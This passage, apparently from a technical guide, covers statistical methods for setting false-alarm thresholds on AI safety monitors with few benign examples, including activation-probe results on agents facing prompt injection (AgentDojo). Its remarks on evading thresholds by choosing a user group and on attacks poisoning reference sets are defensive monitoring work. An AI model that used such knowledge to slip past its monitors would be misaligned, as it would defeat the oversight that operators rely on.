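With 50 reference examples, the correction is stricter than the user asked for because using the third-highest score as the threshold would exceed the tolerance, and there is no rank between the second and third. With 500, the true rate under the corrected threshold exceeds 10% for only 0.5% of reference sets, and chance variation within the window uses nearly all of the tolerance. A cruder method, which bounds the error of the entire estimated distribution, had to use the highest of 100 scores where the beta correction used the sixth-highest. The cruder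 method put 0.04% of windows over budget when the user had allowed 10%, so it was much stricter than necessary.

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, reach the same rule from engineering, where fast approximate models replace slow simulations and data for some regions of an aircraft may be sparse. They want each predictor's error bars, not just the average across predictors, to contain the true value often enough. For a 90% target and 100 examples, they report that about 46% of predictors built in the usual way fall short of 90% (the beta law gives 45%) and about 10% fall below 86%. They address this by choosing a minimum acceptable coverage and a confidence level, then finding the rank that achieves both. Their printed equation for the rank uses the confidence level where it should use one minus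 that level, so implementations should start from the guarantee as stated in the paper.

An operator with little data may find it more useful to run the calculation in reverse, starting with a threshold already in use and using the beta distribution to find a 95% confidence upper bound on its false-alarm rate. If the threshold is the second-highest of forty benign scores, that bound is 11.3%. The operator can keep the threshold from the ordinary rank rule and tell the review team to prepare for up to 11.3% of benign items to be flagged, rather than 5%.

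Neither proposal reduces the number of examples that a budget requires. Both choose from the same ranked scores, and with 20 references, a 5% budget and 95% confidence, neither can find a threshold that qualifies. As the reference set grows, their thresholds converge to the ordinary one.

Zwart and Gao disagree on what the beta law assumes. Zwart derives it from exchangeability, while Gao holds that exchangeability without independence is not enough. Suppose an operator has a log of 21 prompts, draws 20 at random as references, and leaves one as the only live item. The 21 scores are exchangeable, so the last prompt has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest. But the choice of references determines which prompt is left and whether the monitor flags it. The false-alarm rate given those references is therefore either 0% or 100%, which does not follow the beta law, so Gao is right about this case.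 The law does hold for the share of items flagged in an endless stream if the live items are exchangeable with the references and with one another, because such a stream behaves like independent draws from one unknown distribution. It is safest for an operator to assume that the average guarantee needs exchangeability and the 59-example rule needs independence.

### Control on average or with high probability

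Schirmer and colleagues compared the two kinds of guarantee on the same monitors. Their method for control on average is equivalent to the rank rule. For control with high probability, they compute an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate of each candidate threshold and choose the most sensitive threshold whose bound is within the budget. They use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which also works for losses between 0 and 1. For a plain count of false alarms, the beta calculation is at least as tight and sometimes allows a lower threshold.

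One experiment monitored step-by-step solutions to problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition mathematics. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. An alarm on a correct solution counted as a false alarm. Two other experiments used FineHarm, a set of single exchanges with harmful and harmless answers, and a set of Anthropic conversations in which people tried to draw harmful replies from a model. Both kinds of threshold met their guarantees. On the mathematics problems, the threshold with the average guarantee caught more of the wrong solutions, as expected, because it is lower. Detection depended more on the quality of the score than on the choice of guarantee. It was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained on similar data, and stayed below 80% on the conversations.

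Schirmer and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment ten times. That is enough to reveal a method that fails half the time, but not to confirm that a method fails only once in ten or twenty runs. Support for the high-probability guarantee therefore comes from the proof. The experiment is better evidence of how much the guarantee increases missed detections.

They recommend the stricter guarantee when a single violation would be serious and there are many reference examples. The number of thresholds matters too. If a company runs hundreds of monitors, each with its own independent reference set and similar traffic, the overshoots and undershoots will largely cancel, so control on average describes its total workload fairly well. If a company has one monitor and will keep its threshold for a year, its false alarm rate for that year is a single draw from the beta distribution.

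### What counts as one example

All of these counts assume that each reference score corresponds to one opportunity for a false alarm, which is often untrue for agents. If a monitor scores every step and each benign step has a 5% chance of triggering it, a task of ten independent benign steps has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%, chance of at least one false alarm. With 20 steps, the chance is 64.2%.

Steps in one task are seldom independent, so, as Gao points out, the rate per step determines the rate per task only within wide limits. If each of ten steps triggers 5% of the time, the rate per task can be anywhere from 5%, when all ten always trigger together, to 50%, when no two ever do. Collecting more steps would make the 5% estimate more precise but leave the rate per task just as uncertain.

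The remedy is to decide first what burden one alarm imposes and which unit it applies to, such as a prompt, a session or a whole task. The operator then takes the highest score within each benign unit and sets the threshold from these maxima. A task triggers an alarm exactly when its highest-scoring step does, so the rank rule and the beta law apply to the maxima without any assumption about how steps within a task depend on one another.

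If an operator has 59 benign tasks of ten steps each and applies the rank rule at 5% to all 590 steps, the threshold is the 29th-highest step score. For 95% confidence that at most 5% of tasks will raise a false alarm, the threshold must be the highest of all 590 scores. This makes the monitor far less sensitive, but the extra sensitivity of the lower threshold would come with more false alarms for reviewers than the 5% figure suggests.

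Longer tasks tend to have higher maximum scores, so the benign tasks in the reference set need the same mix of lengths as live ones. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness of using one threshold throughout a response, which is that scores may drift as the response goes on. They suggest a separate threshold for each step as future work, but a few dozen examples leave little budget to divide among those thresholds.

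### Correlated examples

Sometimes a step is the right unit to count, as when the monitor blocks individual tool calls and each wrongly blocked call briefly delays the user. The operator then has many more scores, but scores from the same task tend to be similar, so the tenth step of a familiar task adds little information beyond the first nine.

Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for this, known as the design effect. For n examples in equal clusters of m, the effective number of independent examples is about

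n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two examples from the same cluster. Take 400 steps from 40 tasks of ten steps each. If ρ is 0, the steps are worth 400 independent examples. They are worth about 211 if ρ is 0.1, about 73 if it is 0.5, and only 40 if it is 1. The same forty examples that an operator might hope to use at a 5% budget are worth about seven if they come from four tasks and ρ is 0.5. Longer recordings of those four tasks would barely help, because the effective number can never exceed the number of tasks divided by ρ, which is eight.

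The formula is only approximate here because it describes the variance of an average, such as the share of reference scores above a fixed cut-off. For that share, ρ is the correlation between whether one step exceeds the cut-off and whether another does. This can differ from the correlation between the scores themselves, and a handful of tasks is too few to estimate it well. Using the effective number in the 59-example rule therefore gives a useful warning but doesn't preserve the rule's guarantee. The operator can keep the guarantee by taking one score at random from each independent task and discarding the rest.

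### A threshold from two recordings

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, shows how few independent examples a large reference set can contain. The study concerns agreements that limit AI training. An inspector who distrusts a data centre clips a probe to a GPU's power supply and checks whether the current looks like the work the operator has declared. Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and fitted an isolation forest to declared work only. This work was idling and the two stages of serving a language model, prefill (reading prompts) and decode (generating text).

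Kimpson set the threshold at the 0.95 quantile of 340 further windows, for a budget of 5%. That is far more than 59. However, 170 of the windows came from a single decode run and the other 170 from a single idle run. The false-alarm rates show the effect:

| Declared work | Windows | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decode, test day | 340 | 0.6% |
| Idle, test day | 5,994 | 0.1% |
| Idle, in the threshold set | 170 | 9% |

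The idle run in the threshold set happened to score higher than both the decode run and the previous day's idle recordings, so it largely determined the threshold by itself. This made the threshold high and produced very few false alarms. An unusually quiet idle run would have lowered the threshold, and no one could have detected the problem from the 340 windows.

To measure this uncertainty, Kimpson resampled whole runs instead of windows. The threshold in use was 0.629, and the resampled values ranged from 0.545 to 0.641. With only two runs to resample, the upper value is the threshold that the idle run alone would give, and the lower value is presumably the threshold from the decode run alone. The conclusion about detection still holds, but narrowly, because the hidden training run that most resembled declared work never scored below 0.658, just above the highest resampled threshold.

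To estimate uncertainty within a single run, Kimpson resampled blocks of twelve consecutive windows, each covering a minute of recording, to keep neighbouring windows together. This block bootstrap is a common way to account for correlation in time, but it can't represent differences between days. In a rougher check, Kimpson built references from ten windows of one decode run, spread over about four minutes. These references flagged 11% of the rest of the same run and 29% of decode from other days. Ten windows is a small sample, and this check used a different threshold rule, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between them.

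The inspector starts an alarm only when at least three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold. If windows were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false flag, this would happen in about 0.1% of five-window groups. But flags are correlated and arrive in runs, so that estimate is too low. Kimpson measured the alarm rate directly and found one false alarm in 8.35 hours of idling and none during decode. The decode recordings lasted only 28.5 minutes, so the 95% upper bound on the decode rate is 6.3 alarms an hour. That bound is −log 0.05 divided by 0.475 hours, using the same logarithm that gives the 59-example rule. Kimpson calls it approximate because the windows overlap.

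### Certified thresholds on AI agents

Gao applied the whole procedure to monitors that read a language model's activations, the internal numbers that it computes while processing text. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, turns them into a score. The threshold is the lowest-ranked maximum whose 95% upper bound, from the beta law, is within the budget. If none qualifies, the monitor abstains. Gao ran it on four tests: spotting high-stakes requests, predicting refusals, predicting whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in its data (on the benchmark AgentDojo), and predicting failures of an agent that uses a web browser (on ST-WebAgentBench). These are the results for the main activation monitor in each:

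| Test | Independent negative units | Threshold at 5% | False alarms | Detected | Threshold at 10% | False alarms | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | highest | 1.0% | 50% | 3rd | 2.0% | 65% |
| Refusals | 372 | 12th | 1.8% | 72% | 28th | 8.7% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 2nd | 0% | 5% | 5th | 18.7% | 53% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | none | – | – | none | – | – |

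A negative unit supplies a score but does not contain the event of interest, so it serves as a benign example. In the first two tests, the thresholds stayed within their false-alarm budgets. At the 5% budget, adding activations to text features raised detection by 26 percentage points for high-stakes requests and 11 for refusals. Activation monitors can therefore be useful at low false-alarm rates, although Gao had seen earlier results on both benchmarks before running the analysis.

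The AgentDojo test was planned in advance. An agent built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B encountered the planted instruction in a tool's output, and the monitor read the activations at the model's next request. The agent attempted each case ten times. For each case, Gao used the highest score among the safe attempts as the benign score and the highest among the unsafe attempts as the harmful score, so a case with both kinds of attempt supplied one of each. The test had 75 cases with at least one safe attempt and 38 with at least one unsafe attempt.

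A secondary monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts, but at the 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 unsafe cases. The 100 benign cases were enough to certify the threshold, so a shortage of benign examples does not explain the failure. The harmful attempts did not score above the highest-scoring safe ones, and more benign examples can't change that. The main activation monitor detected only two of the 38 unsafe cases.

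At the 10% budget, the main monitors instead raised too many false alarms. The activation monitor raised them on 14 of the 75 cases (18.7%), and the text and combined monitors on 15 (20.0%). The beta law can be used to test whether an unlucky reference set explains this. When the threshold is the fifth-highest of 100 maxima, we expect 3.7 false alarms among 75 new cases. Allowing for chance in both the reference set and the test, Gao calculates that the probability of 14 or more is 0.0017. The test cases therefore almost certainly had a different distribution of scores from the reference cases, and collecting more examples from the old distribution would not protect against that.

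Gao's use of ten attempts per case makes the main test a stress test for systems that retry a failed task. It does not estimate how the monitor would perform on an agent that tries once, or on a system that stops at the first alarm. When Gao recalculated everything with a single attempt per case, the text monitor detected 36% of unsafe cases instead of 5% at the 5% budget, but there were only 14 unsafe cases. The choice of attempt also mattered, as six of ten such single-attempt versions had too few benign cases to set a 5% threshold. The main test had 38 unsafe cases, short of the 40 its plan required, so Gao labels its support insufficient. With 38 cases, zero detections is still compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. The test covered one small model and one type of attack.

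On ST-WebAgentBench the procedure stopped earlier. The agent worked in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records, and the test runs alone yielded 2,237 scored actions. But many runs were variants of the same task, so Gao counted each task template as one unit. This left 23 independent negative units for setting the threshold, fewer than the 29 required for a 10% budget or the 59 for 5%. The monitor therefore abstained at both budgets, despite an AUROC of 0.874. An abstaining monitor raises no false alarms, and Gao warns against reporting this as a success.

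Under the ordinary rank rule, these 23 units would have been enough even for a 5% budget, because setting the threshold at the highest score gives an expected false-alarm rate of 4.2%. The abstention also depends on the 95% confidence level. At 90%, a 10% budget requires only 22 units, so the monitor would have had a threshold. At 95%, the lowest false-alarm rate that 23 units can certify is 12.2%, and six more templates would have been enough to certify 10%.

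## Smoothing the estimated quantile

The rank rule always returns one of the reference scores, so the threshold depends on one or two examples at the top of the list. With a 5% budget, a 39th example moves the threshold from the highest score to the second highest, which may be much lower. With ten examples, the rule returns no threshold. A smoothed quantile interpolates between the reference scores, averages them or fits a curve to them. Operators use smoothing to get a threshold that changes gradually as examples arrive, or p-values below the resolution floor.

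The add-one correction and randomised tie-breaking use only the order of the scores, and both keep the guarantee on false alarms. Smoothing also uses the distances between scores, which depend on the monitor's scale. Suppose the two highest reference scores are 10 and 1,000, and the operator sets the threshold halfway between them, at 505. If the monitor reports base-10 logarithms instead, the scores are 1 and 3, and their midpoint, 2, corresponds to an original score of 100. The rank rule makes the same decisions on either scale. The false-alarm rate of a smoothed threshold varies with the shape of the score distribution, which an operator with a few dozen examples doesn't know.

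### Interpolating between two scores

Most operators who call a quantile function in standard software are already smoothing. Write x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ for the sorted reference scores. An interpolated quantile has the form

(1 − g)xⱼ + g xⱼ₊₁,

where g is the fraction of the way from one score to the next. The place j + g can fall between two ranks, and software packages disagree about where it should fall. SAS's *Sample quantiles* (2017) compares nine definitions that the statisticians Hyndman and Fan collected in 1996. Three of them round, and six interpolate linearly by giving the kth score a quantile level, then drawing straight lines between the scores. Eurostat's *Detailed algorithms* lists these levels. For 20 references and a 5% budget, the choice has a large effect:

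| Definition | Level given to the kth score | Place of the 95% quantile | Expected false-alarm rate, uniform scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 7 | (k − 1)/(n − 1) | 19.05 | 9.3% |
| Type 2 | none (rounds or averages) | 19.5 | 7.1% |
| Type 8 | (k − 1/3)/(n + 1/3) | 19.65 | 6.4% |
| Type 6 | k/(n + 1) | 19.95 | 5.0% |
| Rank rule | none | 20 | 4.8% |

For uniform scores, the formula for the expected false-alarm rate also holds between ranks, so a threshold at place h has an expected rate of 1 − h/(n + 1).

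Type 7 is the default in R, Julia, NumPy and SciPy, according to SAS (2021), while SAS software defaults to type 2. Type 7 gives the highest reference score a level of 1, as if no benign item could score higher. For uniform scores, its expected false-alarm rate exceeds the budget by (1 − 2α)/(n + 1). With a 5% budget, the excess is 4.3 percentage points for 20 references, 2.2 for 40 and 0.9 for 100. With 20 references, the true rate exceeds 5% for about 73% of reference sets, compared with 36% under the rank rule. An operator who calls the default function may not notice the error, because the result looks plausible.

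SAS gives an example with the ten values 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5 and 8. The 95% quantile is 6.65 under type 7 and 8 under type 2. If these were reference scores, the rank rule would give no threshold for a 5% budget, but both software defaults would still return a number, so a user would not see the problem.

Type 6 sets the threshold at position (n + 1)(1 − α) in the sorted scores, which is the rank rule without the rounding. The threshold is the highest score when n is 19 and moves gradually down to the second highest as n rises to 39. Over this range, the rank rule leaves much of the false-alarm budget unused, and type 6 recovers it. With 38 references and uniform scores, the expected false-alarm rate is 5.0% for type 6 and 2.6% for the rank rule.

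For scores that are not uniform, the expected false-alarm rate can differ, but it must lie between 1/(n + 1) and 2/(n + 1) because the threshold lies between the two highest scores. With 38 references the upper limit is 5.1%, so an operator loses almost nothing by interpolating. With 20 the limit is 9.5%, but the rate approaches it only when benign scores crowd against a maximum possible value, as badly scaled probabilities might. For scores with an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, the rate with 20 references is 4.9%.

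Type 6 is therefore a reasonable choice for a fixed budget above the resolution floor, particularly when n is just short of the number at which the rank rule would move down to the next score. Below the floor it doesn't help, because software returns the highest score.

### Averaging all the scores

Harrell and Davis (1982), in *A new distribution-free quantile estimator*, proposed a weighted average of every score in the sample. For the quantile at level p = 1 − α, the weight on the ith lowest score is

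wᵢ = I(i/n) − I((i − 1)/n),

where I(x) is the probability that a beta variable with parameters (n + 1)p and (n + 1)(1 − p) is at most x. The weights add up to 1 and are largest near the quantile itself.

With 20 references and p = 0.95, the parameters are 19.95 and 1.05. The highest score gets a weight of 0.620, the second highest 0.248 and the third 0.089, while the other seventeen share the remaining 0.043. The threshold is a weighted average of all 20 scores, so it must lie below the highest. Under the rank rule, the threshold must be the highest score to keep the expected false-alarm rate under 5%, so the Harrell–Davis threshold always breaks that guarantee. Its expected false-alarm rate is 7.5% for uniform scores and 6.2% for exponential ones.

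Quantargo's *Harrell-Davis Distribution-Free Quantile Estimator*, a documentation page, describes the estimator as the limit of a bootstrap average, which gives some intuition for the weights. With 20 references, 36% of bootstrap samples omit the highest-scoring one. The quantiles of those samples come from lower scores and pull the average down.

Harrell and Davis found their estimator generally "substantially more efficient" than those using one or two scores, across the distributions and quantiles they studied. Efficiency here concerns how far an estimate typically falls from the true quantile. That differs from control of the false-alarm rate, as a calculation for 20 references drawn from an exponential distribution shows. The typical error is the root-mean-square distance between the threshold and the true 95% quantile, which is 3.0:

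| Threshold | Expected false-alarm rate | Typical error of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score (rank rule) | 4.8% | 1.40 |
| Type 6 | 4.9% | 1.34 |
| Harrell–Davis | 6.2% | 0.96 |
| Type 7 | 9.1% | 0.85 |

Type 7 has the lowest squared error of the four methods and the rank rule has the highest, but the order is reversed when they are judged by false alarms, which are what the operator budgets for. Squared error penalises a threshold that is much too high, as the highest of 20 scores sometimes is, even though such a threshold causes no false alarms. A threshold that is slightly too low has a small squared error, but it causes more false alarms because benign scores are still common at that level.

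Averaging more scores also explains little of the lower error. In this example, an interpolated threshold 53% of the way from the second-highest score to the highest has the same expected false-alarm rate as Harrell–Davis, 6.2%, and a typical error of 0.94. At this sample size, Harrell–Davis is steadier mostly because it allows more false alarms.

Akinshin (2021) adds that the estimator is not robust, meaning that one extreme value can shift it substantially. With 40 references and a 5% budget, the highest score has a weight of 0.25. If an attack has slipped into the reference set and scores 1,000 points above everything else, it raises the Harrell–Davis threshold by about 250 points. The rank rule uses the second-highest score, so it does not depend on how extreme the highest one is. Akinshin proposes discarding the scores with low weights, but this would not remove the highest score here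 because its weight is too large.

These problems shrink as the budget covers more reference scores. With 200 references and a 5% budget, ten scores lie above the quantile on average, and the expected false-alarm rate for uniform scores is about 5.2%. Harrell–Davis is also suitable for describing a score distribution, such as when comparing the medians of two monitors, but it has few advantages for setting a threshold near the top of a few dozen scores.

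### Fitting a curve to all the scores

Interpolated and averaged thresholds never exceed the highest reference score. To set a threshold above that score, an operator has to assume something about unobserved benign scores.

The most direct way is to assume that the scores follow a named distribution. If benign scores are normal, the threshold for a 5% budget is the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, and a 0.1% budget needs 3.09 standard deviations. In *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017) prove that an operator who flags items with p-values of at most β should expect at most βN alerts from N independent items, if the items come from the fitted distribution. They used this rule to regulate about 2,500 network detectors that scored more than 1.5 million events in five hours. In a second test, a detector fitted a normal distribution to a summary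 of real network traffic every 30 seconds. The rule failed to keep the alert rate within the bound, which showed that the distribution was a poor fit.

A poor fit matters more at smaller false-alarm budgets. Suppose the scores are exponential but the operator assumes they are normal, and has enough data to estimate the mean and standard deviation exactly. With a 5% budget, the true false-alarm rate is 7.1%. With a 0.1% budget, it is 1.7%, or 17 times the budget. The normal curve roughly matches the middle of the distribution but not the tail, and a few dozen examples contain hardly any scores from the tail that could reveal the mismatch.

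Kernel smoothing avoids naming a distribution. It replaces each reference score with a bell curve centred on that score and averages the n curves. The p-value of a new score s is the share of the averaged curve that lies above s:

p(s) = 1 − (1/n) Σ Φ((s − sᵢ)/h), summed over the reference scores sᵢ,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and the bandwidth h is the standard deviation of each bell. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, use this formula alongside a weighted version designed for shift.

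The monitor still flags an item when p(s) ≤ α. With 20 references, a 5% budget and a very small bandwidth, the threshold falls halfway between the two highest scores, because half of the top two bells' combined area, or one twentieth of the total, lies above that point. A larger bandwidth spreads the curve outwards and usually raises the threshold.

### Choosing the bandwidth

Hennhöfer and Preisach choose h by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate bandwidth, they estimate the density at every reference score from the other n − 1 scores, and they keep the bandwidth that makes the observed scores most likely. Without weights, this means maximising

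L(h) = Σᵢ log[ (1/((n − 1)h)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ φ((sᵢ − sⱼ)/h) ],

where φ is the standard normal density. Leaving out each score in turn matters because a bell centred on a score always predicts that score perfectly, and more so as h shrinks. Without this step the best bandwidth would be zero.

In small reference sets, a single example can still determine the bandwidth. Suppose nineteen scores sit in a tight cluster and one lies 10 points above it. When the procedure leaves out the isolated score, the other bells must be wide enough to reach it. L(h) then reduces to −20 log h − 10²/(2h²) plus a constant, which is largest at h = 10/√20, or about 2.2. The bandwidth is therefore proportional to the isolated score's distance from the cluster, even though smoothing was meant to reduce the dependence on single examples. With a 5% budget, the threshold is about 6.3 points above the cluster and 3.7 below the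 isolated score.

Coarse scores cause the opposite failure. If a language model rates suspicion from 1 to 10 and every rating in the reference set appears at least twice, each left-out score has an exact match among the others. L(h) then grows without limit as h approaches zero. In that limit, the curve puts all its weight on the observed ratings, and any rating above the highest of them gets a p-value of zero. An operator with such scores needs to set a minimum bandwidth by hand or keep using the rank rule.

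### Where a very small p-value comes from

Suppose the highest of 20 reference scores is well separated from the rest, and a new item scores three bandwidths above it. Only the bell centred on the highest reference has noticeable area above the new item's score. A normal distribution has 0.135% of its area more than three standard deviations above its centre, so the p-value is 0.00135/20, or about 0.00007.

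The rank p-value for the same item is 1/21, or 0.048, which is roughly 700 times larger. A rank p-value of 0.00007 would require more than 14,000 references. The operator has 20, which the previous section's calculation showed is compatible with up to 13.9% of benign items scoring above the highest of them. The data don't show how quickly benign scores become rarer above that point.

The small p-value comes from the shape of the normal kernel. A Laplace kernel, whose tails fall off exponentially, gives 0.0012 for the same item when its scale equals h. An Epanechnikov kernel, a parabola that stops one bandwidth from its centre, gives zero. The bandwidth matters just as much. Halving it puts the item six bandwidths out and lowers the normal-kernel p-value to about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, while doubling it raises the p-value to 0.003.

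These differences have no effect with a fixed 5% budget, because every version flags the item, as does the rank rule. They matter when the operator screens a batch with BH. In the earlier example, flagging one item among 1,000 required a p-value of at most 0.0001. With the same 20 examples, the normal kernel gives a p-value low enough to flag the item, but the Laplace kernel does not.

Hennhöfer and Preisach state that kernel p-values are neither conformal nor valid in finite samples. They prove only that if the number of references grows while the bandwidth shrinks slowly enough, the largest error in any p-value tends to zero, so the chance that a benign item gets a p-value below a fixed level u is at most u plus a vanishing error. Because this result concerns absolute error, it offers the least support for the very small p-values that make the method attractive. An error of 0.01 barely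 matters when u is 0.5, but it is 100 times a BH limit of 0.0001.

### What kernel smoothing gained in tests

Hennhöfer and Preisach compared rank, randomised and kernel p-values on nine standard anomaly detection datasets, applying BH with a 10% target. Anomalies made up about 5% of each test batch, and each figure averages 20 random splits of the data. These are the unweighted results for six of the datasets:

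| Dataset | Reference scores | Detected, rank | Detected, randomised | Detected, kernel | False discovery rate, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 106 | 0% | 20% | 50% | 9.5% |
| Ionosphere | 112 | 0% | 15% | 30% | 8.1% |
| WDBC | 178 | 28% | 44% | 39% | 8.6% |
| Breast | 222 | 0% | 9% | 35% | 4.6% |
| Vowels | 703 | 0% | 7% | 12% | 3.5% |
| Satellite | 2,199 | 26% | 27% | 29% | 11.7% |

The zeros result from the resolution floor of rank p-values. Ionosphere had 88 test items and 112 references, so BH with rank p-values had to flag at least eight items or none, but the batch contained only about four anomalies. Kernel p-values don't have this floor. On Musk, which had 1,482 references, all three methods detected every anomaly.

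The experiment's results vary a great deal between splits, which limits what an operator can conclude from them. On Ionosphere, the share of false flags averaged 8.1% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error of that average is about 3.4 points, so the true rate could be somewhat above the 10% target.

The procedure also used labelled anomalies to choose the best of six detectors for each split, and an operator with only benign examples has no such labels. Two of the six, COPOD and ECOD, produce scores that are unsuitable for rank p-values, according to Hennhöfer and colleagues. COPOD was chosen in 11 of the 20 splits on WDBC. Ionosphere and Vowels give the cleanest comparison because a suitable detector was chosen in every split. Kernel smoothing raised detection from zero to 30% on Ionosphere and from zero to 12% on Vowels, about twice the rates for randomised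 p-values.

The smallest reference set in the experiment had 106 scores. With 20 or 40, the kernel contributes a larger part of every small p-value, and the experiment provides no evidence on whether the false discovery rate would stay controlled.

Hennhöfer and colleagues' nonconform package includes the kernel method as an option, with a warning that it does not guarantee control of false discoveries. The method is defensible for ordering a nightly queue, where reviewers start with the lowest p-values and stop when their time runs out, because the order only requires that more suspicious items get lower p-values. For a single monitor, the raw scores would give the same order, so the method helps when an operator has to merge queues from several monitors with different scales. A kernel p-value is a poor basis for automatic blocking unless the operator has checked the false-alarm rate on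 separate benign data.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Kernel smoothing imposes the kernel's tail on the scores. Extreme value theory, which is used to estimate things like the height of floods larger than any on record, offers a more principled way to extend the tail. The main result used here is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. For most common score distributions, the distribution of the amounts by which scores exceed a high level t approaches the generalised Pareto family as t rises. This family has a scale parameter σ and a shape parameter ξ. The tail is heavy if ξ is positive, exponential if ξ is zero, and ends at a finite maximum if ξ is negative.

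Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, turned this into a threshold rule. The operator picks a high level t, subtracts it from the N reference scores that exceed it, and fits σ and ξ to these differences by maximum likelihood. The threshold for a budget α is then

t + (σ/ξ)[(N/(nα))^ξ − 1],

or t + σ log(N/(nα)) when ξ is zero. The ratio N/n estimates how often benign scores exceed t, and the formula works out how much higher the threshold must be to reduce that rate to α. If N/n already equals α, the threshold is t itself.

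Siffer and colleagues start from about 1,000 observations, but a set of 50 leaves few scores to fit. The implementation documented in Georgian's *Streaming Peaks-Over-Threshold (SPOT)* starts the tail at the 95% level by default, which leaves two or three of 50 scores to determine two parameters. StreamAD, another implementation, uses 20 tail points by default, but in a set of 50 these would be the top 40% and would include many ordinary scores. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) describes the general tradeoff, in which a high starting level leaves too few points and a variable estimate, while a low one biases the fit with scores that don't belong to the tail.

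Starting at the 90% level is a compromise that leaves five points. In large samples, the standard error of ξ near zero is about 1/√N, and for five points that formula gives 0.45. The shapes −0.5 and 0.5 are therefore each only about one standard error from an exponential tail. With σ fixed at 1, they lead to very different thresholds:

| Shape ξ | Threshold for a 1% budget | Threshold for a 0.1% budget |
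|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (bounded tail) | t + 1.4 | t + 1.8 |
| 0 (exponential tail) | t + 2.3 | t + 4.6 |
| 0.5 (heavy tail) | t + 4.3 | t + 18 |

If the true tail is exponential and the fit returns a shape parameter of −0.5, an operator with a 0.1% false-alarm budget gets an actual rate of about 1.7%. If the fit returns 0.5 instead, false alarms almost disappear, but a harmful item has to score 18 above t before the monitor flags it. The operator can't tell from the five points which error has occurred.

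With 1,000 independent scores and 50 tail points, the standard error falls to about 0.14, and a fit can reasonably extend a little below the resolution floor of 0.1%. If the scores are steps from only ten agent tasks, most of the tail points may come from one task, and the fit would describe that task. Siffer and colleagues' algorithm does not require labels for its first batch, so an attack in that batch can enter the tail and make it look heavier than the benign tail is.

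### Allowing for error in the tail fit

In *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) address budgets below the resolution floor. They warn that the fitted Pareto quantile can be too low in finite samples, so they use the upper end of its confidence interval instead.

Their method splits the false-alarm budget α into two parts, α₁ and α₂, chosen so that (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) is at least 1 − α. The operator fits the tail, computes an interval that contains the true 1 − α₁ quantile with probability at least 1 − α₂, and uses the upper end of the interval as the threshold. The threshold is then at or above the true quantile with probability at least 1 − α₂. When it is, an independent benign item scores at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α₁. The product of these two probabilities is at least 1 − α, so the expected false-alarm rate is at most α. For a 1% budget,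 an equal split makes each part about 0.5%, so the operator needs 99.5% confidence that the threshold is at or above the 99.5% quantile.

The argument is exact if the confidence interval has its stated coverage, but an interval from a Pareto fit has that coverage only approximately. Pasche and colleagues discuss three ways to compute the interval. The profile likelihood, which tests how far the quantile can move before the data become implausible, usually gives the highest and safest upper end, but the calculation can fail numerically for small samples and very small budgets. The bootstrap may not be cautious enough. The delta method gives an interval symmetric around the estimate, which is unrealistic for extreme quantiles because their uncertainty lies mostly on the upper side. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review, says that the coverage of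 the Pareto approach is asymptotic and depends on certain assumptions.

Pasche and colleagues apply the method to one-day-ahead forecasts of river flow. They report that it improves on the classical conformal method, which gave either infinitely wide intervals or intervals that missed too many extreme flows. The physics of a river gives some reason to expect that moderate floods are informative about severe ones. An operator of an AI monitor has less reason to expect that moderate benign scores are informative about the highest ones, which may come from a rare kind of request that appears in the reference set once or not at all.

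The beta law from the previous section also gives the interval without a tail model. For a 1% budget split equally, this takes 1,054 references, compared with 99 for the ordinary rank rule. The whole reduction in examples therefore comes from assuming that benign scores beyond the data follow the fitted Pareto curve.

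## Pooling references from several tasks or user groups

Extrapolating the tail from a few dozen scores requires assuming how unseen scores are distributed. The alternative is to find more real scores. An operator with twenty benign examples from a new tool may have hundreds from older tools, other customers or other tasks, and could combine them into a pooled reference. A group here means any source whose benign scores share one distribution. Pooling immediately lowers the resolution floor, but different groups usually have different distributions, so a threshold fitted to all of them together may suit none of them.

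### One threshold for all groups, or one for each

Suppose a monitor covers two equally common groups, chat users and programmers. Benign scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but the mean is 0 for chat users and 1 for programmers. To flag 5% of benign items overall, a shared threshold must be about 2.34. It would flag 1% of benign items from chat users and 9% of those from programmers. Separate thresholds of 1.645 for chat users and 2.645 for programmers would flag 5% of benign items in each group.

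The shared threshold also makes detection uneven across groups. If harmful items score an average of three points above their own group's benign average, with the same spread, the shared threshold catches 75% of them among chat users and 95% among programmers. Separate thresholds catch 91% in both groups. Under the shared threshold, an attacker who can choose a group is less likely to be caught by posing as a chat user.

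The imbalance can grow with more groups. A group that makes up a share w of benign traffic can have a false-alarm rate as high as α/w without the overall rate exceeding α. With ten equally common groups and a 5% limit on the overall rate, the monitor could flag half of one group's benign items and none from the other nine.

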